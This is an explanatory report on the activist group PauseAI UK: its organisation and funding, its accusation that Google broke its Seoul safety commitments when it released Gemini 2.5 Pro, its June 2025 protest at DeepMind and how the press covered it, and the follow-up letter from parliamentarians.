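# PauseAI UK and its 2025 protest against Google DeepMind

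## How PauseAI UK became a separate organisation

PauseAI UK campaigns for governments to agree on an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. It is the British chapter of PauseAI, a movement that began in the Netherlands in May 2023, and is led by Joseph Miller. On 30 June 2025 the group protested outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The complaint, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), was that Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to test its models rigorously and be open about the process, but then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the testing report that safety experts looked for.

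The promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which Google and other companies made voluntarily at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They cover frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A developer usually publishes a description of such a model and the results of its safety tests in a model card. It can also give outsiders pre-deployment access, which lets them test the model before its public release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for the British government.

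### What PauseAI wants

Joep Meindertsma, who ran a software firm, put his job on hold to start PauseAI in Utrecht. Its first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The movement asks governments to sign a treaty that would stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In September 2025 PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" from its public statement's description of this pause, because some people took it as a forecast that the pause would be short.

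Miller's *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026), a review of the chapter's work, describes in more detail how a pause might work. An international AI safety agency would decide when it was safe to develop more powerful systems. Any large enough group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, which would give bargaining power to countries afraid of missing out on the benefits. Miller thinks states could enforce this because the supply chain for AI chips is so concentrated. PauseAI UK leaves drafting treaties to others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group.

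Matilda da Rui, the deputy director of PauseAI UK, and Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global (the international organisation), argue that politicians already hear good arguments but lack a reason to act on them. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, they describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They see PauseAI's job as supplying voters who care, which is why it is a protest movement rather than another policy institute. They support a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would back a better one if it turned up.

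Da Rui and Fournes address the objection that no pause is achievable, however many voters want one. They reply that believing a pause is impossible helps make it impossible, and that organised voters would help any serious safety policy, not only a pause. The first reply is weaker, because a government can believe that a pause is possible and still expect its rivals to cheat, and because Da Rui and Fournes also list technical preparation and agreement among elites as conditions, which mostly fall to others. Making politicians hear from their own voters would still require chapters that know their own parliaments, and Britain had the beginnings of a chapter almost from the start.

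### Two men, then a company

By the time PauseAI UK suddenly became visible in the summer of 2025, people had been protesting in London under the PauseAI name for two years. In May 2023 Miller and a fellow campaigner, Alistair Stewart, set up a table and a banner outside DeepMind in King's Cross and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Jones in a local newspaper report, *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. In the plan that PauseAI (2023) posted, the organisers aimed for up to 30 people, considered costumes, and wanted to set a precedent for a regular protest, perhaps a weekly one. Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, calls the event a "two-man protest". That October the group gathered in Parliament Square for what the campaigners billed as their biggest protest yet, as Foot (2023) reported in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*.

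PauseAI UK Ltd dates from 28 December 2023, and PauseAI Global's *Legal information* listed William Baird, not Miller, as the company's director. Baird had managed a farm in New Zealand, learned about AI safety in 2023 and moved to Britain, where he met MPs and helped to organise protests. In December 2024, The Human Podcast's *Why I Dropped Everything To Try Pause AI Development* introduced him as "the UK Director of PauseAI".

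The reasons for setting up companies were practical. *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, a post from the movement's Discord server, argues that a legal entity is essential for receiving funds, and that having several, coordinated by one central body, would make it much simpler to hire people in different countries. The British company came first, almost seven weeks before the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global. PauseAI US registered in California on 24 January 2024, and the Dutch foundation dates from 13 February 2024, according to PauseAI Global's *Legal Information*. When Miller later described PauseAI UK as having been a "division" of PauseAI Global, he was describing how the two worked together.

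The parent did not own PauseAI UK either. CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd*, a June 2026 copy of public company data, shows a company limited by guarantee (a form without shareholders, common among non-profits). One person, who lives in New Zealand, controls it, and it has one director, named as Baird in a January 2025 filing. The company looks close to dormant. Its last reported current assets were £557, and it shares its London address with about 3,200 other companies. It does not seem to have held much of the money PauseAI UK was spending by then.

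### Miller takes over

Miller's rise is first visible in newspaper reports. In February 2025, when around 20 people met in Parliament Square, Jones said only that he had "co-hosted" the protest. On 27 June, three days before the protest at DeepMind, Foot called him "director of Pause AI UK" in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. This fits Miller's own account, written on 5 June 2026, that he had begun giving the chapter most of his time about a year earlier. Until then he had largely run the chapter by himself, and its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. He came from technical AI safety research and was still working on a doctorate at Oxford.

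"Director" here was a job title. The company had not replaced Baird as its legal director, and its annual confirmation statement of December 2025 reported no changes.

Paid posts came last, after PauseAI announced a grant in September 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months. PauseAI used the grant to advertise four posts: a policy director, a community manager, and leads for the British and French chapters. Miller says he volunteered for two and a half years before anyone paid him to run PauseAI UK. If he was counting from the May 2023 protest, he was first paid around November 2025, which would fit the advertised post. He was therefore probably still a volunteer when he led the chapter's protest against DeepMind.

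### What separation meant

The chapter's formal independence is more recent still. In June 2026 Miller wrote that PauseAI was adopting a federated model, in which national chapters are distinct legal entities that raise their own money, and that this model was "only established recently". Parts of it were already in place in late 2025, when PauseAI Global's *PauseAI Organization* described national groups as setting national strategy, typically with their own legal entity. In version 1.0 of its charter, dated 26 March 2026, PauseAI Global (2026) describes the movement as a federation whose members share a mission, values and a message but otherwise have "significant local autonomy". A recognised chapter gets more support from the centre than an informal local group, and has more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

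PauseAI US is outside this arrangement. Miller says it is fully independent and works with the other chapters only informally, and da Rui and Fournes also call it a distinct entity with different leaders and a different approach. This is easy to miss because PauseAI lists Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, among the leaders of national chapters. What PauseAI US does or says should not count for or against PauseAI UK without further evidence.

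The change mainly affected the British chapter's funding. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year by mid-2026, and PauseAI Global had paid for all of it. Global could keep paying only until the end of June 2026, and Miller wrote at the start of that month that the chapter had no funds beyond then. In a reply to a reader's comment on *One Year of PauseAI UK*, he said that individuals had given about £5,000 since he posted it. By early July, PauseAI UK reported that it had raised around £13,000 over two months, which would cover a little over six weeks at £100,000 a year. It also reported having enough money for about three months at its minimum level of spending.

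PauseAI Global was also short of money. da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total resources since 2023 at under $600,000 and expected the funds to run out in October 2026. The timing suggests that PauseAI UK had to start raising its own money when it did because Global could no longer support it, though federation may well be the right design for a movement that lobbies national parliaments. The chapter's finances after July are harder to judge. International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), a report on a September protest outside Downing Street, carries a PauseAI tag, which hints at continued activity but does not establish who organised or paid for the protest.

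Control has moved less than money. In July 2026 Miller named a board of four for PauseAI UK:

- Miller himself, as director;
- David Wood, an author who chairs the London Futurists;
- Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI Global;
- Jonathan Bostock, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Arcadia Impact.

Meindertsma also chairs the board of PauseAI Global, and PauseAI includes Miller in the international leadership team. The two organisations can now disagree, but they share some leaders. Baird is not on the list, although the company data from the month before still showed a single director. Either PauseAI UK Ltd changed its directors after June or the new board governs some other body. Anyone who wants to hold the board legally responsible for the group's decisions would need to know which.

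### Anonymous donors

The board is responsible for approving donations from people who remain publicly anonymous. Miller would prefer to publish every donation, but he says that much of the money on offer depends on public anonymity and that the group needs it to grow and hire.

He describes the danger himself. An anonymous donor might own shares in one AI company and want PauseAI UK to target a competitor. An AI company might hope to benefit from regulation it had helped to shape. Someone betting against AI shares might fund protests to push the price down. An investor who expects the shares to rise might welcome claims that the technology is dangerously powerful. A foreign government might want stricter rules in Britain than at home. Donors can also have decent reasons for secrecy. One who works at an AI company may fear retaliation from their employer, and another may value their privacy.

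Miller rejects hiding donors' names from PauseAI UK as well, since no outsider could verify that the group really did not know them. Under his policy, anyone who gives more than £1,000 must supply a name, an email address and a country of residence, and the group checks for sanctions, political exposure and notoriety. The threshold is low so that nobody can split a large gift into small ones unnoticed. Above £10,000, the donor must also explain where the money came from, whether they are acting for a third party or a foreign power, and whether they have major financial interests in AI, excluding index funds. People with a large stake in AI can still donate, but the gift must come without conditions, and the group will return it if the donor tries to steer strategy. Similar checks apply to advisers who recommend large gifts to their clients.

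These rules are sensible, but they do little to help an outsider check for hidden influence. The board consists of long-standing PauseAI members, so the check depends on insiders looking at the names. PauseAI UK is not a registered charity, because it engages in political activity, so it does not have a charity's extra disclosure duties. Miller also argues that most of the volunteers will never earn anything from the work and that almost every short-term financial incentive points against it. That is good evidence that the campaigners are sincere, but it does little to rule out the donor he describes, who would be content to fund sincere people as long as they picked the right target.

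The British chapter and its company both date from 2023. The leadership changed in 2025, when Miller took over in practice and the movement found the money to pay a British lead. PauseAI Global was still paying the bills that year, and the chapter did not solicit its own donations. The federation's charter and the chapter's search for its own income came in 2026, so the group that accused Google of breaking its word in June 2025 was still a financial and organisational arm of PauseAI Global. This history does not bear directly on the choice of Google as a target.

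## Did Google break its Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google probably broke its Seoul commitment to explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public for five months before Google disclosed whether the British government had tested it. PauseAI also accuses Google of breaking the spirit of its commitment to assess risks before deployment. That charge is harder to settle because Google has not given dates for its tests and the commitments do not define "deployment".

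### What Google promised

The UK government announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among 16 signatories. DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, welcomed the commitments as a way to establish best practices among leading developers. The government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows only one later change, the addition of more companies in February 2025.

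These voluntary commitments contain one deadline, according to the full text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would identify and handle severe risks, by the AI summit in France in February 2025. Google met this deadline with its Frontier Safety Framework, which it published in May 2024 and updated in February 2025. The commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models.

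The dispute turns on four passages:

- Commitment I: companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, "including before deploying that model or system". The assessments should consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or the company's home government.
- Commitment VII: companies will be open with the public about how they carry out the earlier commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they cannot publish with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".
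- Commitment VIII: companies will explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public help to assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their adherence to them.
- The preamble: companies will publicly report what their models can do, their limitations, and which uses are appropriate. The same list of best practices includes internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

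None of this gives UK AISI a right to test anything. A "home government" is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. DeepMind is based in London, so Britain might qualify if DeepMind counts as a signatory in its own right, but "as appropriate" would still leave Google a good deal of choice.

### What Google disclosed, and when

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no safety report. Within days it had extended access to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, TIME reported that August.

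On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when it launched the production version.

Six days later, the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported a similar assurance from Google. The company said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model, although it had given UK AISI earlier versions of Gemini.

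The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is seven pages long and mostly covers the model's design and benchmark scores. The safety results are five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on measures such as how often the model broke content rules and the tone of its refusals. Google said it ran tests under its Frontier Safety Framework before the release but gave no results. It mentioned evaluators from outside the development team, but none from outside the company.

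Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called this documentation "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported the next day that he suspected Google had not finished its safety tests before the release. He said Google might instead have finished them but now be holding back results until a model reached all its users. A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate".

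On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results on dangerous capabilities. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the 9 May edition, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and deception. For each danger Google sets a critical level, at which a model might cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and a lower alert threshold as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks, even though it solved only one of the 13 hard challenges in one set of hacking tests and four of 12 in another. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months, and it planned to test more often and bring forward its safeguards.

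Google wrote in this edition that "third party external testers" had also examined the model's knowledge of weapons. It did not name the testers, and it reported only its own results.

Google published a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in late June, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025). The report covers the whole model family. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, none of the technical reports from those months names the outside testers or mentions whether governments took part.

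Google did not answer until August, when PauseAI UK released an open letter from 60 parliamentarians. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March, and TIME did not report when the other three received it.

### Whether the March release was a deployment

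Doshi described an experimental release as a limited trial in which Google collects feedback and improves the model before the production launch. If only the production launch counts as deployment, Google published the model card before deployment, and UK AISI may also have tested the model before then. If a model is deployed once the public can use it, Google published the card three weeks after deployment, and UK AISI had no pre-deployment access.

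Public access is the more sensible test. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from an experimental model as easily as from a finished one, and a trial open to hundreds of millions of people is hardly limited. The labels also meant little. Google called the model "Preview" in April, but the scores in that card are for the March version, and in May Google went back to calling the same model "Experimental". Google's defence also relies on the March date, since it told Fortune it had done its testing "before the model was released". The August letter asked Google to settle the matter by defining deployment as the point when the public gets access.

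### Testing before release

PauseAI says Google broke the spirit of commitment I because its first safety report came "almost a month" after release and did not mention external testing. The gap was closer to three weeks. More importantly, both complaints are about what Google published, while commitment I is about what it did. Google says it tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise.

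The May model card gives better grounds for suspicion than the delay does. Google wrote in it that tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. The reasoning is that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models that Google develops before the next round of tests should stay below the critical level. Google therefore tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, so it could release a new model before testing it for the most dangerous capabilities.

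Google also changed its wording between April, when it wrote that it had held its evaluations "prior to release", and May, when it wrote only that it had conducted them. This may just be editing, and the April card does list the Frontier Safety Framework tests among the pre-release ones. But Google gave no dates, which would settle whether it ran those tests before release. The dates matter because of the warning about cyberattacks. A company should want to know that a model has passed an alert threshold before releasing it to the public.

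Even on the reading least favorable to Google, the company ran some of its own tests and drew an inference from the previous model. This is arguably an assessment of risk, so Google probably complied with the wording of commitment I.

Giving UK AISI the model only after release arguably went against the spirit of the commitments. Outside testers' results can't inform a decision to release a model if they receive it afterwards, and much of UK AISI's usefulness comes from testing models before the public gets them. Still, commitment I lets Google judge which outside evaluations are appropriate, and one of the other testers may have had the model earlier. Some of PauseAI UK's defenders infer from UK AISI's late access that no outsider had the model before release, which is a reasonable guess but not an established fact.

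Google had given UK AISI an earlier Gemini model before deployment, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from when the commitments were new. The access was minimal, because Google shared only a version trained to be harmless, with the safety filters on. The preamble to the commitments lets companies change their approach if they publicly disclose the change and their reasons. Under that passage, which PauseAI does not cite, Google owed the public an explanation if it had decided to involve UK AISI only after release.

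### PauseAI's change of wording

The Seoul commitments require a risk assessment before deployment. They separately mention external red-teaming but do not say when it should happen. PauseAI's early wording in effect combined the two into a promise of independent testing before release, which the commitments do not contain.

By the time it advertised the June protest, PauseAI was quoting commitments I and VIII and accusing Google of breaching the spirit of one and explicitly breaching the other. This is a much fairer accusation, but the quotation from commitment I is still slanted. The original refers to "internal and external evaluations", and PauseAI replaced "internal and" with an ellipsis, which makes outside testing look more central than it is.

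The background document for the August letter, PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, contains the same cut and a new inaccuracy. It says Google's spokesperson told Fortune that the company had done internal testing before release, but the spokesperson said that the testing *included* internal evaluations, which does not rule out external ones. PauseAI would have done better to quote the pledge on external red-teaming, which is not qualified by "as appropriate".

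### The missing deadline

The commitments do not require a company to report on a model when it releases it. One critic of the August letter raised this objection online to the complaint that Google published too late. The critic also thought that a report within a month of release might be better than one on the day, because a deadline at release could rush the tests and make safety staff set the wrong priorities. The critic added that most of the danger comes from the use of models inside AI companies, which a public release does not affect.

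The critic is right about the text, since neither the pledge to report capabilities nor commitment VII sets a date. Google arguably began to report capabilities on the first day, when it advertised its benchmark results, and it described the model's limitations three weeks later.

Defenders of the letter replied that people who hear such a promise will assume the information comes in time to be useful, and that Google could have specified a delay, such as two months, if it wanted one. They also argued that the delay mattered mainly as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release. The critic then accepted that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the commitments, but did not much care about these ones.

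The point about usefulness is the stronger reply, because a promise of transparency does little for someone using the model today if the company can keep it at any time. A late report is weak evidence of late testing, since a company can finish its tests and still take weeks to write them up. Commitment VII has exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets. Google could have cited them, but it said instead that the model was experimental.

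The promises Google made at the White House in July 2023 support critics of the delay better than the Seoul commitments do. Nolan and Kahn point out that Google agreed to publish reports, including the results of safety evaluations, for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. That ties each report to a particular release, although it still sets no date.

The frameworks that companies published after Seoul have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times the current median.

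### Who else had tested the model

Google's position is weakest on commitment VIII. The words "if at all" mean that a company need not involve any outsiders, but it must still explain whether it has. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* makes the same distinction. A company with no outside testers could comply by saying so in one sentence. Google had several, and for five months it did not disclose who they were or whether a government was among them. Its model card referred to unnamed "external testers", which explained very little.

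Google has some defences. Commitment VIII sets no deadline, does not require names or answers to reporters' questions, and could mean a general account of how a company works with outsiders instead of a separate one for every model. Google was also not alone, since *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* found that no company was explicitly giving such explanations when the commitments were new.

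For these reasons, PauseAI's phrase "explicitly violated" is slightly too strong. But Google did not point reporters to any general account of that kind. It told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", and that UK AISI and others check its models "as part of our development process". That is misleading for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which UK AISI received after the public did, unless development continued until the final version.

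The answers in August met much of what commitment VIII requires, although Google gave them to a magazine after months of pressure. The reported answers still did not mention testing by the American government, which is Google's home government on the ordinary reading of the term, though Fortune had also asked about it.

Other companies had similar lapses. TIME noted that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card, and that xAI had still not published a report for Grok 4, which it released in July. Kahn and Nolan found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's, and reported that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations, and that it had focused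 on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

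## The protest of 30 June 2025 and how it was reported

DeepMind's nearness was especially useful at the end of June 2025, because PauseAI had just brought several dozen volunteers from around the world to London for PauseCon, the movement's first conference. The conference took place on the weekend of 28 and 29 June, and the protest followed on Monday 30 June.

### The training weekend

PauseAI UK ran the conference in Shoreditch, east London, on behalf of PauseAI Global. The event's web page, *PauseCon London 2025* (PauseAI UK, 2025), advertised training in community building, social media strategy and digital organising, with accommodation for up to 50 people. The speakers included Joep Meindertsma, the AI researcher David Krueger, the YouTuber Robert Miles and Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture. The organisers also planned to hand out flyers and recruit for the London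 chapter over the weekend.

The event page lists 96 attendees, but this is probably the number who registered. PauseAI put attendance at over 50, and Miller at around 60. He credits the weekend with giving PauseAI Germany "renewed purpose" before it organised a petition that 150 German professors signed. The weekend also inspired one volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, to start and pay for a second PauseCon in Brussels. People who travel across a continent for a training weekend might have done these things anyway, but meeting each other probably helped.

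PauseAI UK also used the conference to recruit protesters. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Miller explains that people are much easier to sign up for a conference than for a protest, so the group recruits them for the conference and then asks them to register for the protest. One protester, Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress on AI, had flown in from Philadelphia.

Nobody published how many of the protesters came from PauseCon. Since about 60 people attended each event, PauseAI volunteers may have made up most of the crowd, and many of them may have lived abroad. The turnout is therefore better evidence of the members' commitment than of Londoners' worry about AI.

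### From King's Cross to DeepMind

The protesters gathered near King's Cross station early on Monday evening. Ella Hughes, PauseAI's organising director, said in a speech that AI companies were less regulated than sandwich shops. The crowd then walked to DeepMind's office in Handyside Street, chanting, and held a mock trial of Google outside, with a jury and a judge with a gavel.

The comparison with sandwich shops is catchy and partly fair. A British food business must register with its local council and accept hygiene inspections, whereas Google made its Seoul commitments voluntarily. But AI companies must obey general laws, such as data protection law, so the comparison is fair only for safety checks on the product itself.

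On its page for the protest, PauseAI called on Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define "deployment" in line with ordinary usage, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can access it.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing the safety reports on all future models.
3. State, for each model, which government agencies and independent third parties are involved in testing it, and exactly when they test it.

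The demands matched the gaps in Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro: the "experimental" label, the missing deadline and the unnamed testers.

### Why ask for so little?

PauseAI wrote on the same page that its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier AI development, but that it needed "basic accountability" right now. It conceded that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, nobody would be able to hold them to account when competition was fiercer and the models were more dangerous. PauseAI also hoped that holding Google to its word would protect the legitimacy of the international AI summits and make it easier to pass regulation later.

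A narrow demand also suited a protest against a company. PauseAI wants governments to agree on a pause by treaty, which no company can grant. DeepMind could have dismissed a call for a worldwide pause on those grounds, but not a call for a timetable for its own reports. Google could have met all three demands without delaying a model or running extra tests.

Miller later explained more generally that PauseAI UK sometimes pushes for smaller measures because they improve safety directly and can increase the group's influence and credibility. An accusation that a company broke a written promise is easier for a newspaper or a politician to take up than a forecast of human extinction. A politician can support the accusation without taking a view on whether AI will kill everyone.

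The demands asked little of Google, which was also their main weakness. In its first draft of the protest page, PauseAI (2025) had asked Google to "conduct proper external testing before releasing AI models" and to publish the results. On its later sign-up page, it asked only for timely and transparent reports on the tests Google ran before deployment. PauseAI made this change when it corrected its description of the Seoul commitments, since it could hardly ask Google to honour a promise Google had not made. But the change removed the request that would have done most for safety.

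As a result, Google could have satisfied the final version of the demands by announcing that it would publish every report six months after release and that no outsider had tested the model. Such an announcement would have been embarrassing, and PauseAI presumably expected the demands to work through that embarrassment. The demands also didn't say what Google should do if a test went badly, so a company could publish an alarming report on time, name all its testers and keep the model on sale.

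The demands were also in some tension with Miller's view of voluntary promises. In August 2025 he told TIME that such promises "are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". If Google had given in, it would have shown that a voluntary promise and a small protest can be enough, so a refusal would have better served the case for a law. PauseAI could gain something from either outcome, which is useful in a campaign, but it means the stated request and the political purpose were not quite the same.

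The narrow demand may also have confused people about what PauseAI wants. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a round-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the protest and said that PauseAI was "not specifically in favor of an AI moratorium", despite its name. This is wrong, and PauseAI had stated the opposite on the protest page. Miller acknowledges that campaigners face short-term incentives to water down their message, and he considers the group's name a safeguard against this. He expects the name to prevent this kind of mistake, but the round-up warned that the name might be misleading. This is only one post, so it is weak evidence that the narrow demand caused confusion.

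Distance only partly explains why PauseAI chose Google. It explains why a London group would not start with xAI, but OpenAI also has an office in King's Cross, and PauseAI protesters marched past it in February 2026. DeepMind had the advantage of being headquartered there, and the group had held its two-man protest outside the same company in 2023. PauseAI also had an unusually well-documented complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

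### How big was the "biggest protest yet"?

Before the protest, PauseAI described it as the group's biggest. It forecast "more than 100 attendees", and Foot repeated the forecast in the Islington Tribune three days beforehand. An early copy of PauseAI's sign-up page listed 100 people as "Going".

Business Insider counted about 60 protesters, as did the Effective Altruism Forum round-up. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, commenting on *One Year of PauseAI UK*, read Miller's attendance chart as showing more than 100 sign-ups and a turnout closer to 75. Miller replied that Trazzi's comments were "basically valid" but that all the numbers were rough. He wrote that they tend to reflect the largest crowd at any one moment, because people arrive and leave at different times. This could explain the difference between the counts of 60 and 75.

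Whether 60 or 75 people came, this was the largest protest PauseAI had held in Britain, since none of the earlier ones had drawn 50.

It is harder to say how much of the growth reflected rising concern about AI. Only around 20 people had come to the February protest in Parliament Square. Miller says that he was busy at the time and put far less work into it, and that attendance always depends on the effort put into organising. In June the group had a conference, visitors from abroad and a specific grievance, so comparing the two protests mostly shows how much those can add to turnout.

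For the international movement, "biggest" can only mean the biggest in one place. PauseAI had coordinated protests in thirteen countries in May 2024 and a larger global round in February 2025, and the combined crowds may well have been bigger than the one in King's Cross. In September 2025 the movement went further and called the DeepMind protest "the largest AI safety protest ever". This may be true, but only if "safety" excludes people who protest against AI for other reasons.

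Later accounts made the protest sound smaller. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a March 2026 report on a much larger march, referred to "just a few dozen people", and Miller said it had "seemed like a tiny protest". His review of the chapter's year includes the protest in its attendance chart, but its list of achievements mentions only PauseCon for June 2025.

### What the newspapers made of it

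The protest received little coverage at the time. The only original reporting seems to have been one article in Business Insider and two in the Islington Tribune, the local weekly.

Business Insider led with the complaint PauseAI wanted to publicise, that Google had broken its promise on safety, and quoted Hughes's line about sandwich shops. This was a good result for a protest of about 60 people, and it suggests that the narrow accusation was effective with a business publication.

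The article's one important error was to date the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro to April. The model had been public since 25 March, and Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that its safety document was missing. Google released a "Preview" version in April, which may explain the mistake. The wrong date favours Google because the first model card came out on the same day as the Preview version, so a reader who counts from April could conclude that there was hardly any delay to protest about.

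*Activists Question Google’s Commitment to AI Oversight Following Gemini 2.5 Pro Release* (2025), a blog post published the day after the protest, rewrote the Business Insider story and repeated the mistaken April date. It also said that Google had agreed to involve outside experts in evaluating its models, whereas Google had agreed only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Posts like this add no reporting but make the coverage look wider than it was.

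The Islington Tribune covered the protest at greater length but said less about the accusation. In his preview, Foot listed the campaign's worries about fake news, the collapse of democracy, military uses of AI and damage to the environment. He quoted Miller on "dangerous violations of safety commitments" but did not name Gemini, calling it only "a recently released language model". The article ended with a digression on parody pictures people were making with AI, including one of Liz Truss as a lettuce.

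Foot also reported that companies had promised in Seoul to let independent bodies test models before release. The commitments contain no such promise. The mistake probably began with PauseAI, since Foot attributed the claim to the campaigners and it closely matches PauseAI's early sign-up page, which described a pledge of testing "with independent third-party evaluators before release". PauseAI corrected the page.

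A week later, Loubser opened her report on the protest with the warning that AI could wipe everybody out. Bergman told her that things would turn out "bad as in kill you and your kids". Hughes talked about jobs, citing German law graduates who were struggling to find work because firms were using AI for entry-level tasks. The report devoted two sentences to the Seoul commitments and did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or any of the three demands.

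It would be unfair to blame the newspaper for focusing on extinction rather than the broken promise. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, told Loubser that "if anyone builds it, everyone is going to die" was an incredibly likely scenario. A local reporter who hears that from a group's spokesman will not lead with the definition of "deployment". The protesters had come because they feared extinction, and they said so when asked. If PauseAI wanted the story to be about the broken promise, its speakers needed to keep to that subject.

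Some of what they said was also inaccurate. Bergman complained that AI gets released "with no one looking at it at all", but Google had already published results from its own tests. Loubser summarised the pledge more closely than Foot did, but she still wrote that Google had promised "full transparency", although the commitments allow exceptions. That phrase also came from PauseAI, which kept it when it corrected its page.

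Google gave the Tribune the same statement before and after the protest, saying it was committed to developing AI safely and that "we continue to evolve our model testing and reporting". It did not deny breaking the commitments, name a tester or respond to any of the demands. Both articles gave the details so little space that the company was under little pressure to do any of these.

The reports mostly credited the movement as a whole. Foot identified Miller as director of Pause AI UK, but he and Loubser otherwise referred to "Pause AI", and Business Insider also credited PauseAI. The movement's September newsletter named PauseAI UK as the organiser, while PauseAI Global lists the protest among its own milestones. Both attributions are defensible, because the British chapter was then a division of PauseAI Global, Miller hosted the sign-up page and Hughes worked for the wider movement.

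*I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever*, a 2026 MIT Technology Review article about the February march, put the crowd outside DeepMind at "a few dozen people". It described the protest as one of the march's small forerunners, along with the two or three people who heckled outside a talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in May 2023.

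## The letter from parliamentarians and the campaigns that followed

PauseAI UK next took its complaint to politicians, with much more success. On 29 August 2025, two months after the protest, it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The letter called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. Sixty politicians had signed by the day of publication, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now carries 63 names.

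Only 14 of the 63 signatories sit in the House of Commons. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, two of them as bishops, and the other 27 belong to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have little say over national AI policy. All four Green MPs and all four from Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, signed the letter, but only three of the governing Labour Party's roughly 400 MPs did. Peers have no constituents, so the emails cannot explain their signatures, and someone probably approached them separately.

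Still, the list was broad for a group whose largest protest had drawn about 60 people. It included the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne.

The letter's three demands were almost word for word those of the protest, and neither set included a pause. Its main charge, and PauseAI's best argument, was that Google had broken commitment VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders. PauseAI UK also worded the letter more fairly than the background document, keeping the words "as appropriate" when it described the promise to consider independent evaluations. But it again exaggerated the delay before the first model card, and it left out the much fuller card of 28 April.

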